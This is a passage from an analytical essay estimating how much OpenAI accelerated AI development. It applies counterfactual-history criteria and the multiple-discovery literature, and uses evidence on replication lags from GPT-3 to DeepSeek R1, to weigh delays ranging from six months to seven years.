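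The formula leaves out replacement. Most of OpenAI's researchers could have worked elsewhere, and if they and others had done half of what the company did, the effective share would fall from 30% to 15% and the delay from three years to 1.2. The formula also leaves out the company's influence on its rivals, which would lengthen the delay. If the rest of the field had progressed a fifth more slowly without OpenAI's example, the delay would grow from three years to five and a half.

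The assumption of a constant pace is doubtful too. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text from a fixed collection has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although Radar Digital notes that measures of capability showed no comparable jump. If the rest of the field doubled its speed at the end of the seven years, it would make up the missing 30% in a year and a half instead of three. A delay to ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to the delay to AGI, even if every missing piece of work has to be done.

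The formula works only if each contributor's share of the progress, f, can be defined so that the shares add up to 100%, which may not be possible. When an idea and the money to scale it are both essential, removing either loses nearly the whole gain, so Google and OpenAI could each claim 90% of the same progress.

### Illustration 2: waiting for somebody else to have the insight

Suppose instead that everything depended on one insight, such as the realisation that a far larger language model would be worth its cost. If the other groups in the field would find it at a combined rate of r per year, the expected delay is

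1/r.

An expected delay of three years requires an r of about 0.33, and seven years requires about 0.14. Five rivals, each with a rate of 0.067, would together give an r of about 0.33. The guess of three to seven years implies that the chance of somebody else making OpenAI's bet in any given year was between 13% and 28%. If the chance was closer to 60% a year, the expected delay would be about thirteen months.

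Even if the value of r is correct, the actual delay depends largely on chance. With an r of 0.2, the expected delay is five years, but there is an 18% chance that another group has the insight within a year and a 14% chance that nobody has it within ten.

This formula also assumes that the rate, r, is constant. As chips get cheaper, more groups can afford to try an expensive idea, and they need less conviction to try it. If r starts at 0.14 and doubles every year, the median wait is about two years, compared with almost five if r stays at 0.14. The researchers who would have joined OpenAI also raise the rate wherever they go instead, especially if they already believe in scaling.

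After having the insight, a group would still have to raise money, collect data and build the model. The formula leaves out the time this takes, so it gives too short a delay for any group that starts from nothing.

It also treats the insight as indispensable. The commenter accepted that more computation can often make up for weaker methods, and Ho and colleagues' equation shows by how much. Suppose nobody finds an insight that would have cut the computation needed for some capability to one-sixth. If other methods keep improving and spending keeps growing at recent rates, the capability arrives about six and a half months late. If only the price of chips improves, the delay is six and a half years. Missing an insight that persuaded companies to spend in the first place, as GPT-3 may have done, could bring the delay closer to the second figure.

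### How often several people find the same thing

The best evidence about r from outside AI is the history of multiple discovery, in which people working independently find the same thing. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If most discoveries are like this, one laboratory should rarely be years ahead of everyone else.

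William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent discovery or invention by more than one person in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases, which Merton described in 1961. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 34 involved four or more. Merton also argued that most discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if those others had not stopped work when they saw the result in print. The law professor Mark Lemley made a similar argument about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), using examples such as the telephone and the light bulb. He allows for exceptions, many of which began as accidents.

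This literature supports defenders of OpenAI less than it seems to, because multiple discoveries are often far apart in time. Only 20% of Merton's cases fell within a single year, while 34% stretched over ten years or more. If the gaps followed the pattern that the 1/r formula assumes, the first figure would imply an average gap of about four and a half years and the second about nine. Many of these cases come from centuries when news travelled slowly and few people did science, so gaps in modern AI should be much shorter. Still, it is consistent to believe both that nearly every discovery is multiple and that OpenAI was three years ahead.

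A list of multiple discoveries also doesn't show how many discoveries were made by only one person. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared science in 1963 to a thousand blindfolded people picking at random from a thousand apples. On average, one person reaches for each apple, and by chance we would expect two people to reach for 184 of the apples, three for 61 and four for 15. Merton counted 179 double, 51 triple and 17 quadruple discoveries. In the same model, exactly one person reaches for 368 of the apples and nobody reaches for another 368. Merton's list is therefore compatible with single discoveries outnumbering multiple ones. Applied to OpenAI, the model gives a 37% chance that nobody else would have had its insight in the same period.

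Critics also doubt that the discoveries grouped together on these lists were the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of Ogburn and Thomas's entries put different inventions under one general name. John Howells and Ron Katznelson accused Lemley of misreading the history of several inventions, including Edison's lamp. Edison was far from the first to make a wire glow in a bulb, but doing that was a different achievement from making a lamp people could afford to use.

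The same ambiguity affects GPT-3. It certainly had several independent inventors if it is described generally as a "large language model", but it may have had only one in 2020 if the description is precise, such as a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that could do new tasks from a few examples. The relevant number is how many groups would have paid for a model large enough to change other people's minds about scaling. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton counted ideas, which is a different measure because a group can have an idea for years without getting the money to pursue it.

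## Checking the claim against evidence from actual history

Between 2017 and 2022, several laboratories besides OpenAI had the computers to train very large language models, and their papers often record what they built and when. These papers can help test the claim that few others would have made OpenAI's bet.

Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion, projectability, requires that a connecting principle also hold in real cases other than the one it was invoked to explain. Levy argues that without this requirement, anybody could support a counterfactual with a theory made up for that one occasion. The more tests a principle passes, and the more varied they are, the more we can trust it.

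Tetlock and Belkin use Goodman's idea to exclude generalizations that just happen to be true. Virmajoki's example in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* is a person who owns only Adidas shirts. We can't infer from this what brand the next shirt they're given will be. "Few others would have scaled language models" could likewise be a summary of what happened around 2020, mistaken for a rule.

Virmajoki doubts that such tests can eliminate many theories, because no prediction follows from a principle without extra assumptions. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus only because astronomers assumed that no other planet was pulling on it. They had not yet found Neptune. Similarly, a laboratory that published no large model in 2020 may have doubted that scaling would work, lacked the chips, or trained a model and kept it secret. This is a good reason to check the extra assumptions, and we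 can often do so for AI laboratories.

### What the principle predicts

If few others would have scaled language models, we should find that other laboratories did little work on very large models before OpenAI published its results. We should also find that some of them had enough money and chips to build one but chose not to. If nobody else could have afforded GPT-3, the lack of parallel work would be evidence about prices and very little evidence about what other laboratories believed.

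A third prediction is that rivals should have been slow to match GPT-3 once they knew about it. This test is weaker than it looks, because the principle concerns what rivals would have done without OpenAI's example. We would expect fast copying whether they were about to build such a model anyway or had only needed persuading to build one.

"Before OpenAI published its results" could refer to several dates. OpenAI published the first GPT model in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, a paper on scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. A model from late 2019 was therefore developed in parallel with GPT-3, but its developers had already seen GPT-2.

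### Who else was working on scale

Google was scaling language models long before OpenAI existed. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2007 Google model that stored statistics on 300 billion short sequences of words, drawn from two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth as many. Google built the 2007 model to improve machine translation. So it is false as a general rule that companies won't pay to scale language models, since they have paid when they could see what the model was for.

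Baidu came closest to OpenAI's later reasoning. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on larger and larger amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about fifty years' worth of processor time. In all four fields the error ε fell with the amount of training data m according to a power law,

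ε(m) ≈ α m^β,

where α is a constant for the task and β, which is negative, sets how fast the error falls. For translation β was about −0.128. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 8%, and halving the error would have taken about 225 times as much data. Better designs lowered α but left β alone.

The Baidu group also argued for scale on practical grounds. New designs depend on what they called "unreliable epiphany", while a company can plan for the improvements that come from more data and computation. They called it a common belief that larger models trained on more data would be more accurate. They wrote this in December 2017, six months before the first GPT model and just over two years before OpenAI's scaling laws. According to Rae and colleagues, OpenAI's team and another team found power laws for language models independently. Baidu's and OpenAI's work was not completely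 separate, though, since Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before joining OpenAI.

In January 2020, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They asked whether developers could get good conversation just by making a model bigger, or would have to add other components. Human judges marked each reply for whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The basic model averaged 72% on the two scores, a refined version 79%, and people 86%.

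Across versions of Meena, the better a model was at predicting the next piece of text, the higher the judges scored it (R² = 0.93). The team at Google concluded that a chatbot as sensible as a person might be within reach if they could improve its predictions. They therefore had a reason to build larger models before GPT-3 was public.

Google was also using a lot of computation. Ben Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, puts Meena's training at 1.1 × 10²³ operations and GPT-3's at about 3 × 10²³. By his figures, Google used more than a third as much computation as GPT-3 took, on a model with about a seventieth of the parameters. If his figure for Meena is right, Rae and colleagues overstate the gap when they describe GPT-3 as an order of magnitude beyond earlier work in computation.

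Others were building larger models too. NVIDIA published an 8.3-billion-parameter model called Megatron in September 2019. Google's T5 followed in October with 11 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG in February 2020 with 17 billion. If the largest models outside OpenAI had kept growing as fast as they did from Megatron to Turing-NLG, one would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around June 2021, about a year after GPT-3. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Megatron copied the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, but models outside OpenAI were growing.

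### After GPT-3

DeepMind's Gopher is larger than GPT-3, with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind published it in December 2021 but had trained it a year earlier, for 920 hours in November and December 2020, according to the paper's appendix on computation. Anyone who counted published models in mid-2021 would have underestimated how soon DeepMind matched GPT-3.

Google's LaMDA succeeded Meena and had about fifty times as many parameters. According to *LaMDA* (2022), Google trained the largest version, with 137 billion parameters, on 1,024 of its own TPU chips for about 58 days. That was less than two-fifths of the chip time DeepMind used for Gopher. Google had announced this generation of chips in 2018 and grouped them in "pods" of 1,024, so one pod could train a model nearly the size of GPT-3 in about two months. Google therefore probably had enough hardware to build such a model in 2019.

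Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude became publicly available in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

| Work | Laboratory | When the work took place | When it became public | Under way before GPT-3 was public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
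| Scaling study | Baidu | By December 2017 | December 2017 | Yes |
| Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | NVIDIA | By September 2019 | September 2019 | Yes |
| T5, 11 billion | Google | By October 2019 | October 2019 | Yes |
| Meena, 2.6 billion | Google | By January 2020 | January 2020 | Yes |
| Turing-NLG, 17 billion | Microsoft | By February 2020 | February 2020 | Yes |
| Gopher, 280 billion | DeepMind | Training in November and December 2020 | December 2021 | The project probably, the training run no |
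| LaMDA, 137 billion | Google | By January 2022 | Demonstration in May 2021, paper in January 2022 | Its predecessor Meena was |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Google | By April 2022 | April 2022 | No sign of it |
| First Claude | Anthropic | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | No, since Anthropic did not exist |

The first prediction fits the evidence poorly. At least four other companies were studying scale or building ever larger language models before GPT-3 was public. A narrower version still fits, because none of those companies had published a model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters.

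The evidence supports the second prediction better, though people often cite the wrong evidence for it. Google and Anthropic both held back chatbots. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google executives refused requests to open Meena to the public, citing safety and fairness, and two of its leading developers left in 2021 to found a chatbot company. But Google and Anthropic had already trained the models they withheld. Their decisions affected when the public saw those models, not who would have trained one, which is the subject of the scaling claim. The relevant evidence is that neither Baidu, which had published the scaling argument, nor Google, which had the chips, built a GPT-3 in 2018 or 2019.

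### How GPT-3-like models spread

The most detailed study of what followed GPT-3 is also by Cottier, who wrote it at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) compares nine language models, including GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and interviewed or wrote to about thirty experts, about seventeen of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it used all its parameters for every prediction, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ operations to train.

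A replication lag is the time it takes one group to match another's result. Cottier reports two for GPT-3, both measured from the paper's publication in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta published the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 after 23 months, in May 2022. Its model, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across fourteen tests.

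Cottier found that the main obstacle for most groups was the cost of computation, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and the whole project, including trial runs, about $49 million. Meta's equivalent costs two years later were about $1.7 million and $6 million, thanks to better chips, shared software and published advice.

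Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the data and the engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked insight into how useful models like GPT-3 were and how predictable the benefits of scale were. This is the best support for the critics' principle from anyone who has studied the cases closely, but Cottier warns that many of the study's main conclusions depend more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

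Cottier also tried to estimate how far GPT-3 was ahead of its time, by working out when experts would have expected such a model. The average trend in training computation pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. But GPT-3 was never an average model, and unusually expensive models often used about ten times as much computation as the trend. Allowing for that gave July 2020, only two months late. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year early. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average is

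0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months,

with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

The three inputs differ so much that the average depends largely on the weights. The trend also includes OpenAI's own earlier models, so we can't use it to infer what the field would have expected if OpenAI had never existed.

### How far followers trail today

More recent lags are shorter. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. These figures compare overall scores, so they don't measure how long it took to reproduce a particular method.

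The reasoning models of 2024 are a better example of that. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests.

OpenAI had not published its method, but it had announced that reinforcement learning was behind the gains and that they grew with more training and more computation per answer, so rivals knew which approach to try. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024. After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both could be true, and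 we can't infer from the 130-day gap how much of R1 was discovery and how much was copying.

### Copying and independent discovery

A replication lag shows how fast a group can copy something it knows to work, but a counterfactual without OpenAI has to estimate how soon the group would have found it by itself.

Suppose a group needs D months to decide to build a model after seeing somebody else's result, and B months to build it. Its replication lag is D + B. Without anyone's example, it would have taken W months to make the same decision and would have finished after W + B. Estimating how much difference the example made requires knowing W, and the replication lag provides no information about W except that it is probably at least as long as D.

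Most of the lag in Meta's replication was D, the time before the project began. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days from start to trained model, and that Meta published about four months later. That leaves roughly sixteen months of the 23-month lag for D.

However, lags do set a minimum on how long a group would have taken without knowing that something works, assuming that this knowledge never slows a group down. On that assumption, DeepMind would not have had Gopher before December 2020 if nobody had heard of GPT-3. The assumption can fail because a group that sees a rival's result may drop its own project, as Merton thought often happens in science, or enlarge it and finish later.

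Which parallel work counts as independent therefore depends on the counterfactual. If OpenAI stops at GPT-2, the work that qualifies is whatever began before outsiders knew about GPT-3. The first five entries in the table qualify, and they show that other companies were studying scale and building models of up to 17 billion parameters without GPT-3's example. The first Claude doesn't qualify, because former OpenAI staff who had built GPT-3 founded the company that trained it. PaLM doesn't either, because nothing shows that Google would have built it at that size or that soon without seeing GPT-3. LaMDA qualifies only partly. Google would probably have kept improving Meena, but the fiftyfold increase in size came after GPT-3 had shown the benefits of size.

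Gopher is the difficult case. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the people behind Gopher had started scaling up language models soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". They wanted large models for research on communication and alignment. On this account, DeepMind was already working towards a large model before the GPT-3 paper came out. We don't know how large the model would have been without that push, or when DeepMind would have approved the training run. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3's existence sped up both DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

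Gopher's early start is also less independent of OpenAI than it first appears, since Irving had just spent about two years there. Cottier suspects that news of unpublished models sometimes leaks between laboratories, and his best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, the month Irving moved. Even without a leak, a researcher who has worked among people convinced of scaling takes some of that conviction to the next job.

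The standard is much stricter for a world in which nobody founds OpenAI. Megatron, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG all came after GPT-2, and Megatron closely followed GPT-2's design. Of the work in the table, only Baidu's study predates the first GPT model. The table leaves out some other early evidence. In January 2018 a team at Google trained a transformer to write Wikipedia-style articles one word at a time, and OpenAI adopted that version of the transformer for its first GPT model. By the spring of 2018 two other groups had shown that a model trained on a large body of ordinary text could then be adapted to many tasks.

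The main ingredients of the first GPT model were available outside OpenAI, so it is reasonable to infer that somebody would have combined them within a year or two. The same inference does not hold for GPT-3. Baidu found that scale brought predictable gains but did not train a giant language model until after OpenAI had done so. Baidu's power laws predicted how much the error would fall, but they did not predict new abilities such as learning a task from a few examples. Knowing the laws was apparently not enough to make a company spend tens of millions of dollars on one model.

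This suggests a better principle than "few others would have scaled language models". Companies scale up when they can see a use for the result, and before GPT-3 few people saw a use for a general text predictor that justified the expense. This principle fits Google's spending on translation and Meena as well as Baidu's restraint. It also implies that Google would have kept enlarging its chatbots, because it already knew what they were for, and might have reached something like GPT-3 that way.

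### Six months or seven years

Estimates of how much OpenAI sped up AI development range from six months to seven years. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates assume different changes to history.

| Antecedent | What rivals would still have known | Estimated delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not release ChatGPT or GPT-4 | GPT-3, the scaling laws and OpenAI's results with RLHF | About six months | Comparable releases by Google and others |
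| OpenAI does not publish GPT-3 or its scaling laws | GPT-2 and perhaps rumours | Six months (90% interval 1 to 18) | Another group has a model as capable as GPT-3, or finds the scaling laws |
| OpenAI does not scale up GPT-2 or invest in RLHF | GPT-2 | Three to seven years | A system like ChatGPT |
| Nobody founds OpenAI | The transformer, Baidu's study and Google's own research | None with a comparable basis | Any of these |

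The first estimate comes from a commenter on Critch's post, who guessed that Google and others were about six months from releases of their own. These companies had read OpenAI's papers for years and had already trained large models in response. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had also tested Gopher in conversation, both with carefully written instructions and with further training on dialogue. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Six months is plausible for companies in that position because they mainly needed to decide that a release was worth the risk.

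The estimate of three to seven years is for a history without the results that put those companies in that position, so the six-month guess is not evidence against it.

Cottier's estimate is a more serious challenge to the long estimate. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and kept it secret, its rivals would have been in nearly the same position as if OpenAI had never trained it, apart from rumours and people changing jobs. If Cottier is right, another group would have had a comparable model, or at least the scaling laws, by about November 2020, and very probably by November 2021.

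The long estimate puts the first system like ChatGPT in late 2025 at the earliest. In actual history, two and a half years passed between the GPT-3 paper and ChatGPT. Together, the two estimates imply that another group would have taken four or five years to complete the same steps. RLHF could account for some of the extra time, but DeepMind had helped to develop it. Google's reluctance to release its chatbots could account for more. These factors are perhaps enough to defend the lower end of the range, three years. Seven years would require a gap of eight and a half years between a comparable model and a comparable product, even if Cottier's central estimate for the model were six months too low.

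A critic can reply that Cottier's target is too easy, because either a model or the scaling laws would count, and finding the laws is much cheaper than training the model. The reasoning about minimum lags supports this reply. DeepMind, which knew about GPT-3, took seven months to produce a better model, so six months seems short for a group that did not know, unless it found only the laws or settled for a somewhat smaller model. But the other evidence on this antecedent also points to a delay of about a year. The researcher Cottier consulted said so, and extrapolating from the growth in model size up to Turing-NLG gives a similar answer. To defend a delay of several years, the critic would have to explain why rivals would have stopped enlarging their models well below GPT-3's size.

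None of these estimates covers a world in which nobody founds OpenAI. Adding a year or two for somebody else to build the equivalents of GPT and GPT-2 would be a guess. It could be too high, because Sutskever and others who believed in scaling would have been working at the other laboratories, and no measurement of those laboratories' actual speed includes their contribution.

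## Distance in time and events that return history to its course

Rivals' papers and budgets give some idea of when another company would have built a GPT-3. They are much less help in estimating when AGI would arrive, because it is many more steps and years away from the counterfactual change. Levy's criterion of temporal proximity concerns this distance. Each extra step or year adds a chance that some other event will change the outcome.

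Even two years between a change and its supposed effect can be too long for a counterfactual to be plausible. Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 presidential election and was more hawkish than Kennedy, so a President Nixon might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. But Lebow points out that a president that hawkish would probably also have sent American forces to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

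Lebow also sketches a history in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and the world wars and the Holocaust never happen. Mozart develops a new style that keeps Romanticism in check, nationalism stays milder, and Germany and Austria-Hungary develop differently. If each step has a 50% chance, a chain of five steps has a 3% chance and a chain of eight has a 0.4% chance. Lebow accepts that the world might have turned out strikingly different had Mozart lived longer, but nobody can work out which of many possible worlds would have resulted. He therefore asks authors to say whether they are predicting one particular world, a class of worlds, or just some world other than the actual one.

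### Fearon's automata

In a chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's volume, Fearon explained the effect of distance by comparing history with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once, in steps, according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of a row of students. A student wears a hat to the next lesson if exactly one of the two neighbouring students is wearing one now. The student goes without a hat if neither neighbour is wearing one, because hats are then out of fashion, or if both are, because hats are then too popular to be trendy.

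We need to know about two other students to predict whether one student will wear a hat next lesson, and about four to predict three lessons ahead. A mistake about any one of them reverses the prediction. If we are 95% sure about each student and our mistakes are independent, a prediction that depends on k students has a (1 + 0.9ᵏ)/2 chance of being right.

| Lessons ahead | Students who matter | Chance of a correct prediction |
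|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 83% |
| 7 | 8 | 72% |
| 15 | 16 | 59% |
| 31 | 32 | 52% |

The decline is uneven because, under this rule, only two students matter at lessons 2, 4, 8 and 16. We know the rule perfectly, yet small doubts about the starting point make a prediction 31 lessons ahead little better than a coin toss, and historians have doubts about both the starting point and the rules.

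*Predicting Cellular Automata*, by Toole and Page, found that automata that settle into a stable state are highly predictable, while chaotic ones and most of the complex ones are not. Levy notes that the value of the whole stock market is easier to predict over the long term than the short term. AI progress may be like the stock market, with a steady trend that no single event disturbs for long. If so, this would weaken the argument of OpenAI's critics, which requires one event to have disturbed the trend for years.

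Fearon concluded that we should judge a counterfactual's plausibility only when we understand its mechanisms well and it covers too little time and space for several of them to interact chaotically. Estimating when another model like GPT-3 would have appeared comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since the date depends mostly on the cost of computation and the decisions of a few laboratories. Estimating the date of AGI is further from meeting it, because that date depends on research, investment, chip factories, regulation and relations between states, all of which affect one another.

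Lebow finds Fearon's limit far too restrictive. He cites the political scientist Steven Weber, who complained that it rewards people for varying only familiar causes whose effects they think they already understand. The limit also risks giving too much weight to late events. A dropped pass in the last minute of a football game may have cost the team the win, but so may countless earlier plays. Levy's milder version of the criterion allows long chains if the author admits that they are much less certain. This seems the better rule, because a strict limit would exclude the question about AGI.

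Over a long enough time, an event can change an outcome without having made that outcome more likely. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, points out that in a chaotic system the probability of a tornado is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps its wings, even if the flap determines whether the tornado happens. Founding OpenAI could likewise have shifted the date of AGI by years without giving anyone a reason to expect an earlier date rather than a later one. AI progress is surely less chaotic than the weather, since more money and better methods push it in a known direction, but that push accounts for less of the total effect as the years pass.

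### Streetcars

In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and people often call this attack an important cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed. "Pleikus are like streetcars," he said, and anyone who misses one can soon catch another. The next attack might have come from the Vietcong, or the United States might have provoked it to blame the other side.

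Levy uses the term "redirecting counterfactuals" for later events that bring an imagined history back towards its actual course. They are most likely when a small trigger would be enough, under the existing conditions, to produce the outcome. If the first trigger had not occurred, the analyst has to ask whether another would have come before those conditions changed. According to Elman and colleagues, Frank Harvey similarly asks scholars to consider a world in which the cause is missing but the outcome happens anyway. Scholars usually compare the real world only with one in which both are missing.

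When an event is prevented, a similar one does not always take its place. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, an essay on the reliability of counterfactual reasoning, argues that the Russian Civil War probably would not have happened if Lenin had died on the day Alexander Kerensky gained power in 1917. Another radical party could have attempted a coup, but the writer knows of none that seriously considered one. The essay limits this claim to the short and medium term, since some other disaster might have ruined Russia within a few decades.

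If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, another laboratory would probably have built a similar model, since others were already enlarging their language models, though it might have taken a year or more. It is harder to judge whether a similar laboratory would have appeared if OpenAI had not been founded. Few people in 2015 were trying to start a laboratory devoted to AGI, but DeepMind already existed, and fear of it would still have given people a reason to found a rival.

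A counterfactual history that returns to its course can still differ from the real one in the meantime. If the Spanish Armada had landed an army in 1588, Spain would almost certainly have conquered England, according to the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker. They think the English would have freed themselves fairly soon, because Philip III was a much weaker ruler than Philip II and his empire was overextended. Lebow adds that even a short occupation could have had lasting effects elsewhere. Similarly, if AI development had been delayed by two years and later caught up, there would still have been two years without the products, the profits from them and the research on them.

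### 1914 and 1917

Lebow's case for a peaceful 1917 depends on the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany would attack France with nearly all its strength and defeat it before Russia could mobilise. Lebow argues that without the assassination in Sarajevo, Russia's growing strength would have forced the German army to give up the plan by 1917 and adopt a more defensive strategy. Germany would then have had much less reason to strike first in a crisis, and its leaders would have been more cautious.

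Levy finds this picture of 1917 plausible, but objects that German leaders would have found it plausible too. They did not want to live in a world where Russia was too strong to fight, so they would have had a powerful motive to start a war before Russia became that strong, and Levy thinks they very probably would have.

The disagreement is partly about how many sparks would have come before the danger passed. If crises capable of starting a general war come at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

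1 − e^(−rT).

Over the three years from 1914 to 1917, one such crisis every two years would give a 78% chance of war, and one every ten years would give 26%. Levy argues that the rate r would not have stayed constant, because German leaders would have become readier to use or create a crisis as the deadline approached.

Lebow's own review of the literature contains support for Levy. Lebow reports something of a consensus among German historians that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg thought a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chance of winning fell every year. But leaders who believed this had already let the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 pass without a general war, and Franz Ferdinand, who opposed war with Serbia, would still have been alive. Levy himself would first ask whether the other conditions that favoured war in 1914 would have lasted or returned over the next two or three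 years. He has shown that Lebow can't assume a passive Germany, but "in all likelihood" seems too strong.

Lebow had made much the same objection to Ferguson's claim that a larger German army might have prevented the war. France and Russia could have responded, he wrote, and if each had added half as many men as Germany did, the German generals would have been back where they started. Writers can easily overlook such responses in their own counterfactuals even when they notice the omission in someone else's.

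In a world without OpenAI, people would still have responded to events. Microsoft and Musk already feared Google, and the larger its lead grew, the stronger their reasons to fund a rival would have been. This makes it less plausible that Google would have developed language models slowly, with no serious competitor.

### A GPT-3 that comes two years late

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use to train AI models but don't yet. If nobody trains large models for several years while chips keep getting cheaper, the first company to see the value of such models can scale up much faster than the pioneers did in real history. Some defenders of OpenAI therefore argue that its early models made progress smoother without bringing AGI much closer.

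Suppose the first model as capable as GPT-3 had appeared in May 2022 instead of May 2020. GPT-4 actually followed GPT-3 after 34 months. How much the two-year delay would postpone a GPT-4-level model depends on how fast developers progress after the late start.

| Scenario | GPT-3 level | Months between | GPT-4 level | Delay to GPT-4 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | May 2020 | 34 | March 2023 | None |
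| Fast catch-up | May 2022 | 16 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| No catch-up | May 2022 | 34 | March 2025 | 24 months |
| Pace a fifth slower | May 2022 | 42 | November 2025 | 32 months |

The last scenario could happen if companies felt less pressure. In this history, for example, Google has no ChatGPT to respond to in 2022. The fast scenario could happen if more companies joined in. Training Meta's copy of GPT-3 in 2022 cost far less than training the original in 2020, and some of those savings would have been available to everyone.

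Cheaper chips can't produce the fast scenario by themselves. At an improvement of 32% a year, a dollar buys 1.74 times as much computation after two years. Leading developers were increasing their training computation about 4.5-fold a year, so it grew by that same factor of 1.74 every four and a half months. Late starters who spent as much as the pioneers at each stage would therefore cut the delay from 24 months to about 20.

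The rest has to come from increasing spending faster. At the same growth rate, training computation rises about seventyfold in 34 months, and the late starters would have to make that jump in 16. Seventy times GPT-3's computation would have cost between $120 million and $480 million at 2022 prices, depending on whether we start from Meta's $1.7 million or OpenAI's $12 million. Google could easily have paid that, and it already owned large numbers of suitable chips. So most of the overhang would have been money and data centres that companies already had and could use once they decided large models were worth it.

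### The case against an overhang

The supply of chips depends partly on demand for AI. NVIDIA's sales to data centres roughly tripled in the year after ChatGPT's release, to about $47 billion, and that money helped to pay for new designs and more manufacturing capacity. If nobody had wanted to train large models, manufacturers would have built fewer of the chips that a late starter needs. An overhang argument that assumes the same supply of chips without this demand has the same fault as Fogel's counterfactual about early cars.

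This objection weakens the argument more when the delay is longer. Chips take several years to design, so GPT-3 had little influence on those on sale in 2022, and their price would have been about the same without it. But a company trying to buy tens of thousands at once might not have found enough. After ten years without large models, both the price and the quantity would have been quite different.

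Late starters would also have had to gain experience, since engineers learn to keep thousands of chips working on one model mainly by doing it. Much of the shared software and advice that reduced Meta's costs came from people trying to copy GPT-3. After training a first $10 million model with no popular product to show for it, managers might also have hesitated to approve one that cost dozens of times as much. The pioneers raised their spending in stages, with each model helping to justify the next.

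These objections make a full catch-up within 16 months unlikely, but they don't rule out a partial one. Google had the money, chips and engineers, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests how fast a prepared company can move once it knows what works. The 24-month delay seems more likely to shrink to between 12 and 20 months by the time of GPT-4 than to shrink to six months or not at all.

Catch-up also affects preparation time. If language models would have arrived 24 months later without OpenAI's early start, but AGI only six months later, then that early start gave safety researchers 18 extra months between the two.

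### Dates of products and the date of AGI

Suppose we know that GPT-3 would have been 24 months late, but are unsure whether progress afterwards would have been a fifth slower or a fifth faster than in reality. For a capability that actual history reaches m months after GPT-3, and a pace s times the actual one, the delay is

24 + m/s − m.

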